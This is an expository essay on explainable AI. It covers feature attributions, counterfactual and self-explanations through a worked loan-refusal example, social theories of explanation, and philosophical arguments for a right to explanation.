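# Explainable AI as an ethical and social practice: who explanations are for and what they achieve

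## What explainable AI is and who asks for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI, or XAI) is the attempt to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. These systems rank job applicants, estimate the risk that a borrower will default, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and answer questions in ordinary language. People who receive an output often want to know the reason for it, but many systems give none, or give one that is hard to check. XAI researchers develop techniques for producing explanations and study how those explanations affect their readers.

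Definitions of explainable AI differ in what they count as success. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) includes any technical means of making AI understandable to people, even plain information about a system's training data and error rate. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded a large research programme on the subject, asked for more. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency wanted systems that explain their rationale to a user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Another definition, one of several collected in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), sets the aim of making decisions "trusted and easily understandable by humans". But people can trust a decision without understanding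 it, or the reverse, and a bank gains when customers trust its decisions, whether or not the decisions are sound. It therefore matters whether an explanation serves the person who receives it or the organisation that gives it.

### Why many AI systems are opaque

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are hidden. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to understand from functions that an owner keeps secret.

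The complexity comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts numerical weights until its outputs fit past examples, instead of following rules written by engineers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. The effect of each of its 941 weights depended on the others, and large modern networks have billions of weights.

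Secrecy, on the other hand, can hide a fairly simple model. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the calculation. Rudin concludes from the tool's documentation that people could interpret the model if it were not proprietary. Wachter and colleagues mention several reasons companies keep such systems secret, including protecting trade secrets, protecting the privacy of other people in the data, and preventing applicants from gaming a system they understand.

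Lack of expertise is another obstacle, and publishing the model does not remove it. Most people applying for a loan could not use a page of coefficients that a statistician would easily understand. Liao and Varshney say more generally that whether an explanation works depends on what its recipient already knows and wants to do with it.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

A developer who wants an understandable system can choose a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, a decision tree or a points score. Or the developer can train a complex model and then use a separate technique to explain it. Researchers call these explanations "post hoc".

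Rudin's example of a readable model is a list of three rules that the algorithm CORELS produced from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

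Her objection to post hoc explanation is partly logical. Many such explanations are simplified models that imitate the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the bank or court could use it instead of the black box. So it must be wrong somewhere, and an imitation that matches the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account the other 10%. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Liao and Varshney accept the risk of unfaithful explanations but think approximation has its uses. Someone tracing a fault needs the actual chain of causes, while someone who only wants to anticipate the next output may need only a rough rule.

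The usual argument for black boxes is accuracy. Gunning and Aha describe a tension between performance and explainability, and illustrate it with a graph they call notional, on which deep learning has high performance and low explainability. Rudin criticizes an earlier version of the graph because it isn't based on data. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities such as income and debt, and she grants that deep learning brought major gains for images. A lender can therefore often choose a readable model with little loss of accuracy, but nobody has that choice with a general-purpose language model.

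### One refused loan

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 2 points for every €10,000 of yearly income and subtracts 3 for every €10,000 of debt and 1 for each missed payment. It lends to anyone who scores at least 3 points. An applicant with an income of €30,000, a debt of €10,000 and one missed payment gets 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

This is a scoring system in Rudin's sense, a short linear formula with whole-number points, and anyone who has the formula can see why the applicant fell short. But the bank may not disclose the formula. The applicant then depends on whatever explanation the bank gives with the refusal, which could take several quite different forms.

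A *feature attribution* measures how much each input raised or lowered an output relative to a point of comparison, which is often the average case. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns €35,000, owes €5,000 and has 0.5 missed payments.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 (6 points) | €35,000 (7 points) | −1 |
| Debt | €10,000 (−3 points) | €5,000 (−1.5 points) | −1.5 |
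| Missed payments | 1 (−1 point) | 0.5 (−0.5 points) | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | −3 |

Each attribution is the points per unit multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. The three attributions add up to the gap between this applicant's score and the average applicant's, and debt accounts for half of it.

In more complex models, the effect of debt may depend on income, so explaining a score requires more elaborate methods. The popular method SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. A simple version starts from the average applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to this applicant's values, and records how much the output changes at each step. It then averages each input's contribution over every possible order of switching. The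 loan score's three inputs can be switched in six orders, all of which give the figures in the table. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so software usually estimates the answer or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Another well-known method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

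Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show that attributions depend heavily on the baseline, or point of comparison, and that the grounds for choosing one are often unclear. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no missed payments, the attributions become +6, −3 and −1. Income changes from a weakness to the applicant's only strength, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed. An average baseline can also be hard to interpret when a feature comes only in whole numbers, as missed payments do. Chen and colleagues note that the mean of such a feature generally has no natural interpretation.

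A *counterfactual explanation* states how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change. With €5,000 more income, the applicant would have had 7 − 3 − 1 = 3 points and received the loan. With no missed payment, the applicant would have had 6 − 3 − 0 = 3 points, which is also enough. The missed payment had the smallest attribution in the table, yet removing it is enough to reverse the decision. This is possible because the attribution measures distance from the average applicant, while the counterfactual measures distance from the approval line.

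Which of the two changes is smaller depends on how one weighs euros against missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input in the data, then searching for the smallest total change that produces the desired result. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may require changing something the person cannot change.

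The loan example shows why it matters which reasons an explanation includes. "No missed payment" is poor advice, because nobody can undo a past default. But for an applicant who paid on time, it is the most useful line in the letter, because it points to the mistake in the record that led to the refusal. Advice about income helps with recourse, the ability to change one's circumstances so that a future decision is favourable. An applicant can use the line about the missed payment for contestation, which means challenging a past decision as mistaken or unfair in order to have it reversed. A bank that mentions only income is truthful but withholds the fact that the applicant could have disputed.

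A *self-explanation* is a language model's account, in ordinary language, of its own answer. If the bank had a language model apply the formula and then write to the applicant, the model might write, "We declined your application mainly because your debt is high relative to your income. A recent missed payment was also a concern." Most people would find this easier to follow than the table. But the formula doesn't use the ratio of debt to income or the date of a missed payment. The letter is therefore unfaithful to how this applicant came to have 2 points, even though it is a believable description of how lenders think.

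Liao and Varshney also describe explanations by example, such as a similar past applicant who received the same decision. They also describe global explanations, which cover a model's overall behaviour instead of one output. For the loan score, the formula is the global explanation.

### Who asks, and for what

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, deploys, uses or regulates an AI system, or is affected by its outputs. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) divide stakeholders into five classes and use the term "desideratum" for what each class wants. All five classes are involved in the refused loan.

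The *developers*, who built the score, want to know whether it works as they intended, and explanations can expose embarrassing errors. Rudin recounts how a neural network for reading X-rays picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment rather than the patient's body. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system and answers for its decisions. It wants staff and customers to accept the score, and it wants to comply with the law, which in Europe arguably includes a right to explanation.

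The loan officer who works with the score is its *user*. She may know something that the formula leaves out, such as that the applicant missed a payment while in hospital. To weigh that fact properly, she has to know how much the missed payment has already lowered the score. The applicant is the *affected person*, who may want to understand the refusal, dispute it or do better next time. A financial supervisor is the *regulator*, who is interested in how the bank treats thousands of applicants and only occasionally in this one. The classes can overlap. A loan officer who applies for a loan at her own bank is both a user and an affected person.

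Their wishes sometimes conflict. A short, reassuring letter may reduce complaints to the bank but give the applicant nothing to act on. The full formula would suit the supervisor, but the bank might fear that customers would arrange their finances to satisfy it.

### Trust, fairness and accountability

Advocates of explanation appeal to three goods above all, and each of the words has more than one meaning.

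*Trust* is the willingness to rely on a system's output without checking everything behind it. An explanation should help the loan officer tell good advice from bad, so that her trust depends on the quality of the advice. Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. More trust is therefore not a success in itself. Langer and colleagues warn that users with too little trust keep interfering with a system that works, while users with too much stop questioning the system.

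*Fairness* can refer to an outcome, as when a bank refuses people because of their gender or ethnicity. Procedural fairness concerns how the bank reached its decision. An explanation should show the grounds for a decision so that people can see whether any were improper. However, although the loan score uses neither gender nor ethnicity, an explanation of one refusal cannot show whether using the score leads the bank to refuse one group far more often than another. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis will usually be better for finding systematic bias.

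*Accountability* is a relation in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An explanation should give those others something to question, so that the applicant, a court or the supervisor can ask the bank why it deducts a full point for a missed payment. Langer and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for finding out who is to blame for a mistake. In the wider sense, a letter full of reasons makes the bank no more accountable if nobody has the power to question it.

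### From expert systems to conversational systems

The idea of explainable AI is about half a century old. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s followed rules that engineers had written with the help of specialists. The standard example is MYCIN, a medical program for diagnosing infections and suggesting treatments. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) ranks it among the first programs to offer explanations, which it gave as answers to the questions "Why" and "How". A typical MYCIN rule held that if an organism was gram-negative and round, there was strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*. Such a rule was easy to turn into a readable sentence. When a later program, XPLAIN, requested a patient's calcium level and the doctor asked why, it answered that it was checking for a sensitivity due to calcium before starting therapy.

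Doctors were not convinced. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this history, physicians ignored advice that came without a rationale, and restating the program's rules was a poor way to provide one. Some rules existed only to make the software run, and others left out the causal link between symptom and disease that would have explained them. NEOMYCIN, a descendant of MYCIN, tried to fix this by also explaining its diagnostic strategy. The review suggests that explanations designed for end users may have been more useful to developers, a pattern that critics would find again decades later. MYCIN's failure to enter practice is weak evidence about its explanations, because clinics had no computer terminals at the time and staff had to type in patient data by hand.

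Interest in explanations revived when machine learning, which doesn't produce readable rules, spread to lending, medicine and the courts. DARPA drew up its programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). LIME appeared in 2016, followed in 2017 by SHAP and the counterfactual proposal of Wachter and colleagues. In 2018, Rudin called for an end to explaining black boxes. Liao and Varshney call this period the field's second wave.

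Conversational systems have since changed what an explanation looks like to most people. Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and receive several fluent paragraphs. MYCIN also answered typed questions in words, but its explanations came from rules the program had actually applied. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, with no guarantee that they match the computation behind the answer.

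### How one can tell whether explanations work

Most publications that Langer and colleagues reviewed asserted, without testing this, that explanations would satisfy some stakeholder's wishes. Gunning and Aha insist on tests with people, because no automatic measure of a model can show whether its explanations help anyone. DARPA's evaluators planned to compare people who worked with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and to include a conventional system without explanations as a control.

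Experiments of this kind can show that an explanation changed what people understood or did. Their weakness is that volunteers judging invented loan applications risk nothing. Field studies follow loan officers and applicants whose decisions have consequences, but so much else happens in a working bank that it is hard to tell which effects the explanation caused. Interviews and surveys show what people want from an explanation, which may differ from what helps them.

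Other questions can be answered without participants. A computer can confirm that €5,000 more income reverses the refusal, and formal analysis can establish what an attribution method will or will not reveal about any model of a given type. Neither can show whether the applicant can earn the extra €5,000. Theories of explanation from philosophy and psychology provide a standard for a good answer to "why", and moral argument addresses whether the bank owes the applicant an answer even when it changes nothing. Statutes and court rulings establish what a bank must disclose, but only enforcement records can show whether banks comply.

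## Theories of explanation as a social act

Philosophers and psychologists were studying how people explain things to each other long before engineers tried to make computers do it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) gathered this work for AI researchers, drawing on more than 250 publications. Much of the later theory builds on or criticizes the paper, which was published in a journal in 2019. Miller complained that developers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what a layperson needs to hear.

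Tim Miller's "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences" (2019) reports four main findings about how people explain things. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect to hear one or two causes, selected from many. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. And because they explain things in conversation, what they say depends on what they think the other person already knows.

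### Why this rather than that

Miller calls what happened the *fact*, and the alternative the questioner has in mind the *foil*. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may be wondering why she didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question but useless for the second, since the heat was an equally good reason to turn on the air conditioning.

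The refused loan applicant had 2 points and needed 3, but the correct explanation depends on what he compares his refusal with. If he asks why he was refused rather than approved, the bank can point to the missed payment, which took a point off his score. Perhaps the bank lent to him a year ago, when he had the same income and the same missed payment but owed only €5,000. If he asks what has changed, the answer is his debt, because his score was then 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5. Or he may ask why a colleague with the same debt and a missed payment of her own got a loan. The answer is then income, because she earns €40,000 and so had 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 points.

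Miller here follows the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose rule is that such answers should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This is usually easier than giving a complete explanation. In Miller's example, a program sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. "It has six legs" explains why the program labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, even though bees and flies have six legs too.

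The baseline of a feature attribution is also a kind of foil. Comparing the applicant with the average applicant explains why his score was below average, which he probably didn't ask. People often leave the foil unstated, and Miller suggests that a system could then assume they mean the normal case. That is sensible for a medical test, where the normal case is a healthy patient. In lending, it gives the bank some power, because the bank chooses the foil and the foil determines which reason the applicant hears.

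Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. A supervisor examining the bank's score might well ask this kind of question.

Even with a foil, there are usually too many causes to mention. One short story about a fatal car accident, used in a psychological study, contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. People prefer causes that are unusual or intentional. They say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, which was just as necessary but is present at every launch. They also tend to pick causes they disapprove of. In an experiment that Miller describes, people read about a man who made several stops, and they were more likely to name a stop as a cause if they thought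 it inappropriate, such as a stop for a burger. The missed payment is both unusual and blameworthy, so it is a natural explanation for the refusal, although the debt lost the applicant three times as many points.

Miller's finding about statistics is harder to apply to lending. In his example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%, because she wants to know what was wrong with her own answers. The bank can tell an applicant that it refused the loan because the formula subtracts a point for a missed payment. But if the applicant asks why it does so, the answer may be that past borrowers with missed payments defaulted more often, so the causal explanation rests only on a statistic about other people.

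### Finding a cause and conveying it

Miller separates the cognitive process of working out a cause from the social process of conveying it to someone. He takes the distinction from the psychologist Denis Hilton's 1990 conversational model. In that model, the explainer first diagnoses why something happened, then presents the result to fill a particular gap in the other person's knowledge. Most XAI techniques address only the diagnosis. In Miller's view, showing people a chain of causes leaves them to construct the explanation themselves.

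An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues supports the model. Participants read a police report about George, a boy charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a listener. Some believed the listener already knew about George's character, and others believed the listener knew how the fight had come about. Participants tended to mention whatever they thought the listener didn't know, so their explanations of the same event differed.

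Hilton argued that explanations follow the rules, or maxims, that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation. Grice grouped the maxims under four headings, and a refusal letter can break any of them.

| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | A breach in the bank's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "Your debt is high relative to your income", when the formula uses no such ratio |
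| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs and no more | "Your score was too low", with no mention of the inputs |
| Relation | Say what is relevant | A paragraph about the bank's commitment to responsible lending |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Adverse repayment event" for a missed payment |

Because listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, they also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If the letter mentions only income, an applicant who assumes the bank is being cooperative will wrongly conclude that the missed payment did not affect the decision.

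Irrelevant details in an explanation also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant facts about David, the predictions became less extreme, apparently because participants assumed the facts were relevant. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared among participants who learned that the facts had come up at random. A letter that surrounds the decisive reason with friendly detail could weaken that reason in the same way.

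Grice was describing people who want the conversation to succeed. A bank and an applicant it has refused share that aim only in part, since the clearest explanation may also be the most likely to prompt a complaint. The applicant will expect the bank's letter to follow Grice's maxims, but the maxims give the bank no motive to do so.

### Explanation as joint work

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, think Hilton's account makes the listener too passive, because the explainer still decides what to say and then says it. They also object to the usual remedy, which is to personalise an explanation using information collected beforehand, such as the user's expertise and preferences, because the user's understanding changes from one sentence to the next. They therefore describe explanation as *co-constructed*, meaning that both people shape it as they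 go, including the question it answers.

Suppose the applicant visits the branch. The loan officer tells him he was one point short and lost three points for his debt. He frowns and says he has always paid on time. She notices that he is thinking about his payment record rather than the size of his debt, so she tells him the bank has a missed payment on file from March. "I didn't miss anything in March," he says. "I was changing banks." They are now discussing whether the record is right, which isn't the question he came with. She explains that he lost the one point he needed because of the missed payment, and asks what he plans to do. He says he will get proof of the transfer from his old bank.

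A letter could have contained every fact in this conversation, but its writer would have had to guess which ones the applicant would dispute. Rohlfing and colleagues call the thing to be explained a "moving target" for this reason. One of the two central concepts in their framework is *monitoring*, or keeping track of what the other person has understood, as the officer does when she responds to the frown. The other is *scaffolding*, or giving support that fits the person's present understanding so that they can manage the next step.

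The second idea comes from research on children. *Social Explainable AI* (Främling, Lim and Rohlfing, 2023), the report of a research meeting, describes how a parent reads a picture book with a small child. The parent points, asks "What's that?" and supplies the answer until the child can take over that part. The report also stresses that people signal understanding and confusion without words. A system that receives only typed questions cannot detect signals such as a frown.

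The officer's last question also tested the applicant's understanding. Miller describes a proposal by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton that explainers should test their listeners' understanding before ending an explanation, because people can believe they have understood when they haven't. Asking the applicant what he will do next reveals more than asking whether everything is clear.

Conversational AI makes back-and-forth explanation practical on a large scale, and Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers should stop treating conversation as just a way to present explanations. In one of their scenarios, Margaret, who is 72, uses a health app that advises her to raise a concern with her doctor. When she asks why, the app lists her blood pressure readings and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. She reads the message twice, doesn't understand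 it, and says nothing at her next appointment. In another, an AI tutor gives a student called Kimi the same correct explanation three times, but it doesn't address her mistake. The scenarios are composites based on earlier research, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

There is also a case for giving everyone the same written explanation. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that explanations owed to a whole political community need not be tailored to each citizen. It is enough that any reasonably competent member can tell whether those in power are using it legitimately. Tailoring could even make scrutiny harder, because if every applicant has a different conversation with the bank, a journalist or a court has no single account to examine.

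### Who owes an answer

The officer answers the applicant because it is her job. Khalifa and Millson (2020) generalise this in *Explanatory Obligations*, arguing that a person is obliged to explain something if and only if their role makes them responsible for answering why it is so. They reject the view that the obligation comes from a gap in knowledge or from the questioner's interests. A neighbour who knows the bank's formula has no duty to tell the applicant, even if the applicant badly wants to know.

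Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* treats a contrastive why-question as a kind of challenge and an explanation as a reply to it. This fits the applicant's question about his colleague better than the idea of a knowledge gap does. When he asks "Why her and not me?", he suggests that the bank may have treated him unfairly, and a good reply has to address that suggestion by standards the wider community accepts, which already brings explanation close to accountability.

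*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) extends this idea to machines. People rarely demand reasons from a program that answers quiz questions, because whoever judges the answers already knows the right ones. A system with a socially consequential role should come with the reasons, evidence and means of review that the role requires.

Any theory based on roles has the weakness that organisations largely define the roles. A bank can tell its officers to read out the letter and say nothing more, and the company that built the score may have no dealings with applicants. The theory identifies who must answer once the roles are settled, but whether the bank was entitled to settle them that way is a moral and legal question.

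### The user and the organisation

Ehsan and Riedl (2020) asked in *Human-centered Explainable AI* whom AI should be explainable to. They gave the name human-centred explainable AI to an approach that starts from the people who receive explanations and the social setting in which they work. They used it to question several assumptions XAI researchers had made.

Explainability may depend as much on the person as on the model, since an engineer and a passenger need different explanations of the same self-driving car. Ehsan and Riedl question the assumption that a good explanation leads the user to accept the output, and ask whether designers should sometimes aim for reflection and reasonable doubt instead. They discuss a US hospital where software decides the order in which radiologists look at cases. If it ranks an emergency patient too low, a radiologist who has learned to accept its explanations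 will make the delay worse. Ehsan and Riedl admit that nobody yet knows how to evaluate explanations designed to encourage reflection and doubt.

Ehsan and Riedl also question the assumption that an AI system is used by one person alone. In their main example, an engineer has to decide how much cloud computing capacity to buy, where too little could crash the company's systems and too much wastes money. An AI system recommends an amount and justifies it with past usage data. The engineer may understand the explanation perfectly and still hesitate, because she will have to answer to several other teams if the recommendation is wrong. Ehsan and Riedl therefore count the organisation as part of the system. They suggest showing her how colleagues have responded to the recommendation, for example through upvotes. Researchers later explored this idea in interviews under the name "social transparency".

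The example makes a strong case that a technical explanation may not be enough for someone to act on, but the case for the proposed remedy is weaker. Upvotes show what colleagues think, and if the colleagues are wrong, their upvotes make a bad recommendation harder to resist. The experiment Ehsan and Riedl outline would measure people's confidence in their decisions, which could rise whether or not the decisions improve.

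### People who do not ask

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) point out in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that people often avoid information. Theories of dialogue, by contrast, assume that somebody wants to talk. Beretta and Rinzivillo borrow a framework from Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein to explain when people avoid information. In this framework, people estimate whether knowing something will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. They seek the information if the estimates are favourable, and ignore or actively avoid it otherwise.

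The estimates are often wrong. A loan officer who has found the score reliable may see no point in reading its reasons, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A refused applicant may leave the letter unopened because he expects it to upset him or is sure he already knows what it says. If the letter mentions a missed payment that never happened, he won't find out. People can also ask for too much explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine a user who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome because he believes that understanding the forecast will help him prevent that outcome. But the outcome depends on things he can't influence.

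The paper applies established psychology to AI and contains no new data, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It does expose a weakness in explanations given on request, which protect only the people who think to ask. Explaining every step to everyone also has a drawback, because people trying to finish a task may stop reading.

### Where understanding and accountability conflict

In everyday life, people accept partial explanations and often prefer a neat one to a true one. In experiments that Miller reviews, Tania Lombrozo described patients whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Participants leaned towards the single disease even when she gave them figures that made the combination more likely, and they switched only when it was much more likely. Miller concludes that if the aim of an AI's explanation is to win a user's trust, it may sometimes be better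 to offer a less likely explanation that is more convincing. He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals.

Ehsan and Riedl asked 60 people to think aloud while playing the video game *Frogger*, then trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of their comments to produce similar comments for a game-playing AI. One version of the network received only the small area of the screen that the AI used. The other received the whole screen, so it could mention things that had played no part in the AI's choice. Participants who compared the two generally preferred the more detailed rationales, which the whole-screen version was designed to produce. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their technique sacrifices accuracy about the AI's decision-making for speed.

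Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, found something similar with software that detects fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake, then instructed a language model to explain the software's verdicts in those terms, such as whether a review contained details of real experience. In a test, 166 participants rated these explanations above highlights of the words that had influenced the software, on measures including understandability, trust and persuasiveness. But these ratings don't measure accuracy, and the interviewees' clues may have had little to do with how the software reached its verdicts.

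Mathur and Desai give a warning of this kind in their third scenario. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. A considerate human would say the same. However, the assistant may have put the reply together from earlier parts of the conversation after making the recommendation, and David cannot tell whether it did. He also sees less reason to check the reply when it closely fits what he said.

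*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that humans are notoriously inaccurate about the reasons for their own decisions. But a loan officer who gives a reason can be held to it. Her manager can ask whether she applied it to the previous customer and will expect her to apply it to the next. An AI-generated rationale carries no such commitment unless the bank agrees to treat it as its own.

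Some systems can give explanations that are both contrastive and faithful. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses Miller's synthesis to design explanations for a program that schedules hospital nurses. The program gives every broken rule a penalty, such as 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference and 7 for putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three. To explain a choice, it works out what the alternative would have led to. If someone asks why Zelda works days rather than nights, it can report that working nights would go against her stated preference. The answer is short, addresses the foil, and comes from the same rules that produced the schedule.

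Choosing which reasons to give remains a problem even when every reason given is true. In another study that Miller reviews, Kulesza and colleagues explained song recommendations to people with varying accuracy and completeness. Participants understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort to use. One well-chosen reason may still be the most useful reply for an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but a court reviewing the bank needs the reasons that the reply left out. The bank can meet both needs if it keeps a full record and lets the applicant keep asking questions. If it gives only the short answer, he understands the decision only through the reasons the bank chose.

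Theory cannot predict how often these problems arise or how many applicants will open the letter. Most of the experiments behind Miller's synthesis involve people explaining accidents, fights and illnesses to other people, and listeners may make different assumptions about software than about a human speaker. Rohlfing and colleagues expect conversation to improve understanding, but it may also make people more willing to follow bad advice. Only experiments on reliance can show which effect is stronger.

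## Moral arguments for and against a right to explanation

Some philosophers hold that a refused loan applicant has a right to an explanation, even if the bank's rules don't require anyone to give one. This is a strong claim, because a right would oblige the bank to explain even when doing so is costly or embarrassing. Several critics agree that explanations can be valuable but deny that people have a right to them. Both sides are arguing about what institutions ought to do, which may differ from what the law requires.

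### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools, where only 8% of eighth graders performed at grade level in mathematics. The city introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

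Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to argue that the city owed its teachers an answer. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. Such a limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives. The burden it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

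Vredenburgh appeals to an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to satisfy them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Under IMPACT, teachers could not object to criteria they had never seen, adapt their teaching to them, or show that a rating was wrong. She compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without learning the charge against him.

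Vredenburgh limits her argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, so it does not imply that every unexplained decision wrongs someone. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules is spread across many officials. Customers of an ordinary shop can protect themselves by going elsewhere, but nobody can opt out of the courts, and few people can do without work or credit. She argues that when people cannot leave, those in charge exercise power legitimately only if everyone has a real chance to follow the rules and correct mistakes. Opacity in either software or a traditional bureaucracy removes that chance.

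Vredenburgh still has to show that people need explanations and not just evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests, and got none of the jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint without any explanation from the employers. She replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. A person who knows only the score is unlikely to realise that there is anything to object to, because he would also have to know what the test is supposed to measure and why the employer thinks it matters.

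Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation. A *rule-based normative explanation* gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or applying it. A *rule-based causal explanation* gives the rule and what generally produces the result the institution wants. The bank would therefore have to disclose how it scores applications, say why it deducts a point for a missed payment, and tell applicants what helps borrowers repay. It would not have to reveal anyone's private motives or trace each step of a computation. The causal explanation also reduces gaming, because it encourages people to become better borrowers instead of merely looking like them.

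She has the most difficulty with the cost condition. A simple explanation may omit what someone needs, a detailed one may be useful only to experts, and writing a personal one for everybody would be expensive. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, plus experts who help people use it for free. She cites an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread people's yearly income evenly across the year even though many claimants had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debt notices without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

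Another of Vredenburgh's examples shows that a general rule is not always enough. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. They needed that fact about their own file, and Vredenburgh's free experts could supply it only if the institution gave them access to the file.

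Her account also has difficulty with models too complex for any short rule to describe well. She says that false explanations are useless or harmful, yet she accepts simplified rules that are only approximately true. Her answer depends on the stakes. If a high-stakes system allocates harms or entitlements and people cannot learn how to satisfy it, the right forbids its use. She allows more abstract explanations for other benefits, such as a job with one of many employers. Since she discusses credit as an entitlement, a bank that accepts her view may have to give up a model it cannot explain.

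### Explanations for citizens

For Vredenburgh, explanations go to the person affected by a decision. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. In his view, good ends alone do not make power acceptable, even when a dictator is wise and kind. Those who hold power must also follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it, which comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it.

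Political philosophers have long argued for *public justification*, the idea that people with power should be able to justify its use to those it affects. Lazar thinks that, besides a justification of the result, citizens must be able to find out how the powerful reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it. In one of his examples, a town appoints 1,000 special litter constables, but a computer selects them in secret and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, neither you nor any bystander can check whether the constable is genuine, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

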